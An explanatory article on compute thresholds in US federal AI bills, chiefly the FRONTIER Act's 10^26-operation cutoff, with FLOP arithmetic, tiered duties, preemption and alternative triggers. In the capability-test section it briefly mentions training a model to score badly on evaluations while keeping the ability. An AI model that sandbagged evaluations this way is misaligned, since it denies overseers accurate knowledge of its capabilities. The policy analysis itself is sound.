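# Compute thresholds in US federal AI legislation

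## What a compute threshold is and what it decides in a federal bill

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation that a law uses to determine which AI models it regulates. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the oversight of advanced AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Suppose two companies each train a language model on the same 40 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). One model has 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the other has 450 billion. The two models would probably behave much alike, but the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold falls between them. The company with the larger model would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time of release, and would have to tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. The company with the smaller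 model would have neither duty.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOPs, short for floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Strictly, the term refers to arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, but the FRONTIER Act counts "integer or floating-point operations", so its total also includes whole-number arithmetic.

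A total is different from a speed, and the two are easy to confuse because chip makers advertise their products in FLOP per second. To turn a speed into a total, one multiplies by the time the chips ran and by the share of their peak speed they actually reached. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI training runs, works through a small case: 2,500 days of work on an older Nvidia chip, the V100, with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilization. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is

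2,500 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is about one twelve-thousandth of the FRONTIER Act's number. For the newer H100 chip, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) assume a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilization. At that rate, 25,000 chips would take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations (about 2.3 million chip-days). A company with 2,500 chips could reach the same total in about two and a half years, and both runs would count the same under a threshold measured in FLOP.

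The exponent in 10²⁶ is the number of zeros after the 1, so 10²⁶ is ten times as large as 10²⁵. On the same 25,000 chips, a developer would reach 10²⁵ in about nine days. An amendment that lowered the exponent from 26 to 25 would therefore cover training runs a tenth the size.

### Estimating the total from the model's design

A developer can also estimate training compute without looking at the chips at all. The standard rule is

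training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from adding the operations in the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a technical guide to the transformer design that most language models share, gets the same 6 by adding up the large multiplications in every layer. The derivation leaves out the comparison of tokens with one another, which takes little compute for short inputs but much more for long ones, so the rule somewhat underestimates the compute used to train a model mostly on long documents.

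Here is the sum for the company with 400 billion (4 × 10¹¹) parameters and 40 trillion (4 × 10¹³) tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 96 × 10²⁴ = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 4% short of 10²⁶. The result for a model with 450 billion parameters is 1.08 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold. The smaller model would also slightly exceed it if the company trained it on 42 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion.

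The rule of thumb isn't precise enough to reliably show which side of the cutoff a model this close to it falls on. The European Commission, which has to apply a compute threshold under the EU's AI Act, accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A 30% margin around 9.6 × 10²⁵ runs from about 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶, a range that includes the FRONTIER Act's cutoff. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model includes neither an estimation method nor a margin of error. A developer this close to the cutoff would want to check its hardware records, and might choose to train a bit less.

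The rule assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, so it needs a correction for a common type called mixture-of-experts models. In these, most of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts in which each token is sent to four. A large batch of text may well use all 128, but each token requires computation only from its own four and the parts of the model that every token passes through. The formula should therefore use the number of parameters active for one token. Epoch AI's guide makes the same adjustment.

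The correction can be very large. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion of them for each token. If its developer had trained it on 40 trillion tokens (a figure chosen only to match the example above), the correct estimate would be about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who used the full 125 billion parameters would get 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twenty times too high, and would wrongly conclude that the model exceeded a law's 10²⁵ threshold.

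### Who is covered, and who owes what

A compute threshold in a bill can determine whether the law covers a developer at all and which duties a covered developer owes. People often conflate these two functions when they argue about "the threshold."

The FRONTIER Act uses training compute to determine what it covers. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A specialized model, such as one for weather forecasting, would not be covered however much compute it used. A frontier developer is any entity that has trained a frontier model or has begun to. Coverage can therefore start before training is finished, which is workable only because developers can estimate compute in advance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute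 for Law & AI, lists this as one of the main advantages of compute as a legal test, because nobody can generally measure a model's capabilities until after it is trained.

Epoch AI estimates that the first publicly known model to exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. By extrapolating the trend, it projected that around 30 notable models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One company may have several of these models.

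The FRONTIER Act assigns duties by company size, measured by a developer's revenue and its spending on AI. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes these duties as tiered requirements. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's other lead sponsor, every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also write and follow a public plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest must also retain an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that assesses whether the developer adequately controls catastrophic risk.

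A compute threshold can also determine which models carry heavier duties. The EU's AI Act places some duties on all providers of general-purpose models and adds heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall into that category at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute.

How strict a compute threshold is depends on which duties it triggers, and this matters a good deal for small companies. If a bill attaches every duty to a single cutoff, lowering that cutoff exposes a startup to all of them at once. In a tiered bill, the same change would expose the startup only to the lightest duties, because its revenue and spending would still be too low for the rest to apply.

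Crossing the threshold gives the developer a set of duties, but it doesn't mean that anyone has found the model dangerous. No official has to examine the model first, and the developer need not have done anything wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, the civil penalties are for failing to carry out those duties, and for most duties they are up to $1 million per violation per day. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk. Because both proxies are approximate, some harmless models will fall above the threshold and some worrying ones below it.

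The FRONTIER Act uses a different test when it deals with danger directly. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model only after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk through harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to Trahan's office, the Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and that order lapses after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order.

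The compute number still matters here because this emergency power covers only frontier models. The Secretary could not use the power on the company that trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if its model turned out to be alarming.

### How a bill moves, and what it does to state law

A compute threshold has legal force only once the bill containing it becomes law, and a bill can stall at several points before that. Many bills begin as discussion drafts, which sponsors circulate before formally introducing a bill. The purpose is to collect comments from other lawmakers and experts (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The FRONTIER Act came out of one such draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026.

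Next, a member introduces the bill, which receives a number, and the chamber's leadership refers it to one or more committees. LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that on July 23 it became H.R. 9925 and was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. A committee that wants to move a bill holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose and vote on amendments, then vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Members can change a compute threshold at markup with a simple amendment.

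After markup, the bill still needs a floor vote (a vote of the whole House or Senate), and many bills never get one. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A bill that passes one chamber must then pass the other in identical form and go to the president for signature. A bill that is unfinished when a two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

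Much of the bargaining over these bills has concerned preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even if their rules wouldn't conflict with federal ones. The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause targets frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their protections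 for minors and their rules on how people and businesses use AI.

A bill can instead set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. Rep. Sara Jacobs called one such proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

A compute threshold matters more when a bill also preempts state law. The company in the earlier example, at 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, has no duties under the FRONTIER Act. If courts read the Act's preemption clause broadly, as covering AI developers in general, states could not impose new duties of these kinds on that company either, and no government would regulate it on those subjects. If courts read the clause as covering only developers above the threshold, states could still regulate everyone below it. A bill that sets only a federal minimum avoids this gap because states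 can still add their own duties.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals on frontier AI. They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte is not formally sponsoring; Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3 (Targeted News Service); and the SAFE AI Act from Jacobs and Reps. Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of them, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

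## Choosing what to measure: compute, capability, revenue or spending

The FRONTIER Act uses training compute to decide which models it covers. A bill could instead cover models that do well on tests of dangerous skills, companies above a certain revenue or research budget, or services with many users. It could also require an agency to keep a list of covered models.

Five questions help in comparing these options. Can a developer know before training whether the law will cover it? Can an outsider check whether a developer is covered? How closely does the measure track the danger lawmakers worry about? How easily could a company avoid coverage? How much does the test cost to apply? Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, rated eleven measures on nearly the same questions, and the first three rows of the table mostly follow their ratings. They didn't rate company finances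 or agency lists.

| Measure | Known before training? | Can an outsider check? | Link to danger | Difficulty of avoiding it | Cost of applying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, from chip or cloud records | Medium | High | Low |
| Tested capability | No | Only with access to the model | Medium to high | Low to medium | High |
| Number of users | No | Partly | High for some risks, low for others | High | Low |
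| Revenue or research spending | Usually | Yes, from audited accounts | Loose | Medium | Low to medium |
| Agency list | Only if the agency decides early | Yes, if the list is public | Depends on the agency | High | High for the agency |

Compute is a practical measure but only a moderately good indicator of danger. Capability tests generally indicate danger better but are less practical, and most of the debate over what to measure is about this tradeoff.

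### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argued that compute was the most suitable measure for picking out models that deserve a closer look. One of their reasons was that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, so a law can require strong security during training, when a thief could already copy the model.

Compute is also hard to disguise. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold, while keeping the same methods, gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can often lower a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) without making the model any less useful.

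Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small developers. Assuming that an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million and one of 10²⁵ about $7 million. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper.

They treated compute as only a rough proxy for risk, because compute loosely tracks a model's loss (its error in predicting text), loss loosely tracks capability, and capability loosely tracks risk. They therefore wanted compute to determine mainly which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards a developer needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

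Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds to decide what needs closer study. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and conducts a fuller study only if it does. The FRONTIER Act has a similar division between its reporting duties and its emergency power to suspend a model.

### How well compute tracks danger

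The best-known criticism came from Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere For AI, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to follow.

Much of the evidence concerns small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best daily score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, a model more than twenty times its size. Hooker attributes these gains to better data and to methods that add little training compute, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

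Hooker also argues that nobody can say at what amount of compute a given dangerous ability will appear. Researchers can forecast a model's loss from its compute fairly well, but its skill at particular tasks often improves erratically. Compute also misses things that plainly affect risk. For example, a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same amount of compute alike, even if only one has had safety training.

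The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks as an argument against using compute as a first filter. It compares parameter counts, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data. It also shows new small models overtaking old large ones, which doesn't mean that small models match the best large models of their own time. The filter fails in the way Hooker fears only if a model below the threshold is dangerous enough to need regulating.

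How well a compute threshold works depends on what the law is for. It should keep identifying the leading models, because the leading companies keep using more compute. It will work less well if Congress wants to catch every model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, because better methods will gradually give that ability to models below any fixed threshold. A fixed threshold also becomes too broad for watching only the leading models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) found that such a threshold covers more models every year, and many of those will no longer be near the frontier.

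How much these errors matter depends on what the law requires of developers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), replying to Hooker among others, considers a rule that developers must register large models with the government. If the threshold is too low, some companies have to file paperwork that regulators didn't intend to require of them. A rule that stops a company from releasing a model needs much more careful targeting. Even so, the paper concludes that cost and compute may be the only tenable proxies until government agencies can evaluate models well.

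Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it has more computing time to work on each question. This inference compute does not count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to the smaller o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

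Caputo (2025) explains that while developers improved models mainly by enlarging their initial training runs, a government could watch who was buying compute and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. Inference compute breaks that connection between training compute and ability. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a user could raise a below-threshold model to the level of one above the threshold by giving it more inference compute. Counting inference compute toward the legal total wouldn't solve this neatly, because coverage would then depend partly on how someone used the model. However, gains from extra inference tend to level off, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might get little benefit from most of it.

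Heim and Koessler considered a possible fix called effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in method. A developer would report how much compute its model would have needed with older techniques. But that figure depends on the performance measure chosen, and an outsider may need the company's trade secrets to check it. They advised regulators not to use effective compute yet.

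These criticisms weaken the case for compute on one of the five questions but mostly don't affect the other four. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want the law to rely on something other than compute, concede that no one has found another property of models that works better as a proxy. *Beyond Training* (2026), published two years after o1, still calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen, but notes that none of the regimes it examined imposes any duty tied to inference.

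### Why capability tests come second

Many people would still rather measure capability directly. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to assign the definition to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. CAISI would base it on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, accepts compute as a workable proxy but also wants definitions to focus on capability. In principle, such a definition would cover dangerous small models and exclude harmless large ones.

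A capability threshold is difficult to apply because someone has to test the model first. Suppose a law covered only models that can give expert help in making a biological weapon. A developer that hasn't tested for this doesn't know whether the law covers its model. The law can't order the developer to test, because it applies only to developers whose models have already been shown to have this capability. Congress could order everyone to test, but that would put one of the most expensive duties on all small developers. Or it could decide who has to test by using a measure that costs less to check, and compute is the obvious candidate.

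A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to investigate their models, since discovering a dangerous ability would bring regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies will avoid such research and avoid disclosing what they find. This would be a serious loss, because the public still depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks.

Capability tests are also easier to manipulate than compute totals. A company can choose the evaluations it expects to do best on, or train a model to score badly while keeping the ability. Even honest testers can reach the wrong conclusion, because failing to find an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it, and small changes in a question's wording can change the result. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for known dangers can miss kinds of failure nobody has anticipated.

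Some of this has improved since 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that CAISI now has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to assess their models before release. Officials with that experience should be able to write better tests. But these companies were already known to be at the frontier, so the agreements don't help much with identifying new ones.

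The EU's AI Act uses both compute and capability. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This gives developers a reason to test their models, but also a reason to do so in ways that understate capability, so an official still has to check the results.

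### Letting an agency refine the definition

The EU can also designate a smaller model individually, which is close to having an agency keep a list. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Institute for Law & AI report, describes an American precedent. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company needs a license to manufacture a new chemical, and a chemical is new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of known substances. An AI law like this would cover each model until regulators became familiar with it.

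Defining frontier models by their unfamiliar abilities captures what people mean by "frontier" quite well, but it is hard to put into practice. The agency would probably have to use a proxy for those abilities or classify models one at a time under a set procedure. With case-by-case classification, a developer would have to wait for a decision before it knew its duties.

The institute's report is more useful on how to divide the work between Congress and an agency. Congress can put a basic definition in the statute, where it has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, and tell an agency to issue a more detailed definition and revise it as the technology changes. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, took a similar approach. It described dangerous models in general terms, told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions, and used 10²⁶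 operations as a placeholder until the department acted. Arnold and Bernardo likewise stress in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that a capable body should regularly update which models a policy covers.

Congress now has to word such an instruction carefully. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The institute gives the example of a dispute over the phrase "small electric motor", which the Energy Department read to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, and in 2011 a court found the phrase ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would be more likely to choose the better reading itself. Congress can avoid most of this trouble by stating explicitly that the agency may define "frontier model" and change the definition.

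Deciding how much freedom to give the agency is harder. If Congress lets it change only the number of operations, the agency will be unable to switch to another measure if compute stops being a good one. U.S. export controls on supercomputers had a similar problem in the 1990s and early 2000s. They rated machines by millions of theoretical operations per second, and the government had to revise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

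A very broad grant of power would let unelected officials choose which companies to regulate, and a court might reject their choice under the major questions doctrine. This doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. An agency that switched to a capability test after ten years of using compute could face such a challenge.

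### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers should regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, and pay less attention than they have to which of a company's models cross a threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main reason for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that some of the danger doesn't come from any single model. A company might guard an important training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each well below the compute threshold. They think AI is more like banking than like drugs. American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates drugs one by one, and a pill doesn't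 usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

A law aimed at the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model, because it can require regular reports on whatever the company is training or running. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that required a report for each new model would have to specify which of these changes are big enough to count.

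They suggest using research spending as the trigger, and their sample language covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Ball also wrote a complete model statute. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025) would require any developer that has spent at least $1 billion over the preceding 36 months to publish a safety and security framework. That averages about $333 million a year, a third of the annual amount in the sample language.

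The model statute counts spending that is recognized under standard U.S. accounting rules and "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development. This includes spending on data, staff and contracted services, but not general corporate overhead. Frontier research means work to train models on broad data with the "express or foreseeable aim" of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks and showing adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to a typical person's. A company must also count its affiliates' spending, and owning 25% of the voting interests is enough to make two companies affiliates.

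A spending threshold is harder to apply than its dollar figure suggests. The definition of spending doesn't mention computing hardware. Rented chips would presumably count as a contracted service, but a company that buys chips usually spreads their cost over several years and may use them for both research and serving customers, so accountants would have to work out how much of the cost to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes common standards for compute and spending tests, partly to prevent companies from gaming them and partly to keep companies from cutting safety work to lower their totals.

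Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company would struggle to evade a spending threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and an attempt to hide would be easy to notice because only five to ten U.S. firms are at the frontier.

If cheap but dangerous models became common, many of their developers would spend far too little for the law to cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for regulating those developers, but argue that the companies at the frontier would still need rules of their own.

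Timing is another weakness, at least in Ball's model statute. It counts past spending, and a newly covered developer has 120 days to publish its framework after the spending total first appears in audited accounts. A new company that raised $2 billion and put most of it into one training run might release the model before its first deadline. The sample language Ball co-wrote handles this better because it includes planned spending.

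Revenue is easier to verify than research spending, but it is an even weaker sign of danger. A laboratory about to release its first powerful model may have no revenue, while a supermarket chain has plenty. The number of users is more closely linked to some harms. Ball's statute uses a separate test of 25 million monthly users for a duty to publish how a model should behave when minors may use the product, and the measure suits that purpose. A user count wouldn't help with a model stolen before release, because the model would have no users yet.

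### Combining compute with company size

Each measure has gaps, so many bills use more than one. Joining them with "or" covers more models than joining them with "and". Versions of California's SB 1047 used both. In May 2024 the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test would have included efficient models below the compute threshold. The final version dropped the performance test and covered models above the threshold only if their training compute also cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper.

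The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), which Rep. Beyer introduced in March 2026 with Reps. Lawler and Jacobs, uses "or" throughout. A company that provides a foundation model becomes a "covered entity" if the model meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs very well at tasks that could pose a significant risk, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users.
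- Users download it more than 10 million times a month, if it is the kind of model a user typically downloads once.
- Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the company.

The first condition doesn't specify a test or who would run it, so a company would have to judge its own model. The Federal Trade Commission could update the bill's numbers, including a count of "monthly output instances" in the first condition, although that condition contains no such count. The bill has no revenue or spending test. Small businesses would get guidance and a single three-month grace period from penalties. The bill's broad coverage is easier to defend because it mainly requires companies to disclose information and exempts fully open-source models.

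The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act carry heavier duties, and both combine compute with company size. According to Maldonado, the draft has the same design as SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047: a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest rules only for developers that also have large revenues. CSIS finds that U.S. bills often pair a high compute threshold with a cost or revenue test. It also finds that the more modest state bills became law while the most demanding ones failed, and that core elements of the enacted bills are now inspiring a federal bill. An advantage of this design for Congress is that the largest developers already have to follow it in California.

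The pairing is also practical. Compute identifies who is building advanced models early enough for them to prepare, and company size is a reasonable guide to who can pay for an audit. As training gets cheaper and more startups cross the compute threshold, the size test exempts them from the expensive duties even if the compute threshold stays the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending trigger but accept a combination like this as a sensible intermediate step, so long as the duties apply to the company's conduct as a whole.

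If a law covers only developers that meet both a compute threshold and a size test, the size test can only reduce the number of developers covered. The FRONTIER Act would not cover a small company that trains a dangerous model below the compute threshold, however low Congress set the revenue figure. Only a lower compute threshold or a separate capability clause would cover that company.

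## Choosing the number: 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or higher

Almost every American law and bill with a compute threshold sets it at 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union chose 10²⁵. None of these texts contains an estimate of how much training makes a model dangerous, and the American lawmakers who adopted 10²⁶ after 2023 seem mostly to have copied it from earlier texts.

### Where the numbers came from

The US threshold of 10²⁶ operations goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report to the government if they were developing a model with more than that amount of training compute. The drafters gave no reason for the figure, which they meant only as a placeholder.

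The threshold of 10²⁶ may have been chosen to exclude the models then on the market and cover a later, larger generation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023. The threshold was nearly five times as high. The first publicly known model above it, xAI's Grok-3, came out a month after Trump revoked the order. xAI may still have had to report on it earlier, because the order also applied to models in development.

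For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set a much lower threshold of 10²³. It again gave no reason, but it listed biological weapons among the dangers, and biological models are much smaller than chatbots. Epoch AI searched in 2025 for biological models above 10²⁵ and found none that a developer had made public, so the general threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed every public model in the field.

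The order also covered large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the cutoff as 10²⁰ operations per second, together with fast networking between the machines. This speed fits the threshold for models, a total of 10²⁶ operations, quite well. A cluster running at that speed would reach that total in a million seconds, or about twelve days. At 40% utilization it would take about a month.

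Five senators led by Mitt Romney used both figures again in December 2024, in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, or S. 5616. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models before release. The bill covered a model only if it met three conditions:

- Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
- It was either broadly capable or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cyber operations.
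- People in the United States could use it.

S. 5616 left out the separate 10²³ threshold for biology. A specialized biological model therefore had to exceed 10²⁶, the same threshold as for other models, to be covered, and no publicly known one came close. The bill's findings discuss terrorism and weapons but don't explain why the threshold is 10²⁶. Every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to send Congress any recommended changes to the definition, based on what models could do. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after the bill was introduced.

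In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used 10²⁶ as the threshold for a much heavier duty. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar a company from releasing a model above the threshold unless it took part in a testing program at the Energy Department. The company would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. Breaking these rules would cost at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the threshold as deliberately high, so that the program would cover only the most advanced models, not routine commercial AI. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

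Lawmakers had thus used the same number for a duty to report to the government and for a condition on releasing a model. If they had chosen it by weighing the burden on developers against the danger, the two requirements would probably have different thresholds.

California also adopted 10²⁶ in SB 53, followed by New York in the RAISE Act and Illinois in SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three states have enacted their laws. Anthropic supported SB 53 and at the time called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

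The federal text follows California's closely. The table compares SB 53 with the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act and the July FRONTIER Act. The text of SB 53 comes from Counsel Stack's reproduction, and the entries for the draft come from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
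| Kind of model | Foundation model | Foundation model | Foundation model |
| Who is a frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to | As in SB 53, but only with revenue above $50 million | As in SB 53 |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The same amounts | The same amounts |
| Must the harm come from a single incident? | Yes | No | Yes |

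SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also share the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" and the three-part definition of a foundation model. The July bill returned to the California definitions in this table that the June draft had departed from. A developer that already tracks its compute for California could therefore use most of the same records for the federal law, whereas a different federal number would give it two thresholds to watch. That is a reasonable argument for 10²⁶, although it is unrelated to how dangerous a model of that size is.

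The European number has a somewhat different purpose, since it only creates a presumption about a model. The AI Act's preamble justifies using compute as an approximation of capability and calls the figure an initial threshold, but doesn't explain how it was chosen. The figure is roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so it covered leading models that were already on sale. European officials can exempt models above the threshold and include models below it, so an error in the number does less harm than in a law with no such procedure. Some in Europe think 10²⁵ is now too low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the number to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

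### How many models each threshold covers

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models exceed any of these thresholds, so the available counts are mostly estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and the size of their training data, both of which an outsider needs for the formula in the first section.

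The most detailed count of models above 10²⁵ is Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five. The rest are from Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection, France's Mistral, Saudi Arabia's Aramco, and ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China. Another 22 models were probably below 10²⁵, but Epoch AI couldn't rule them out.

Epoch AI grades nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Some entries depend on an assumption. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. Epoch AI listed the model at 10²⁵ anyway because it performed better than Inflection-2, for which Inflection had reported that amount.

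For some models whose developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. It fitted a curve relating scores to compute for models with known totals, then read off the compute that matched the undisclosed model's scores. To check the method, it left out models with known totals one at a time and estimated their compute the same way. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the true total was 7.9 × 10²⁴ and the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put the model above the European threshold. Errors of this size matter little in a list of large models, but a regulator trying to prove that a particular company had crossed the threshold would want the company's own records.

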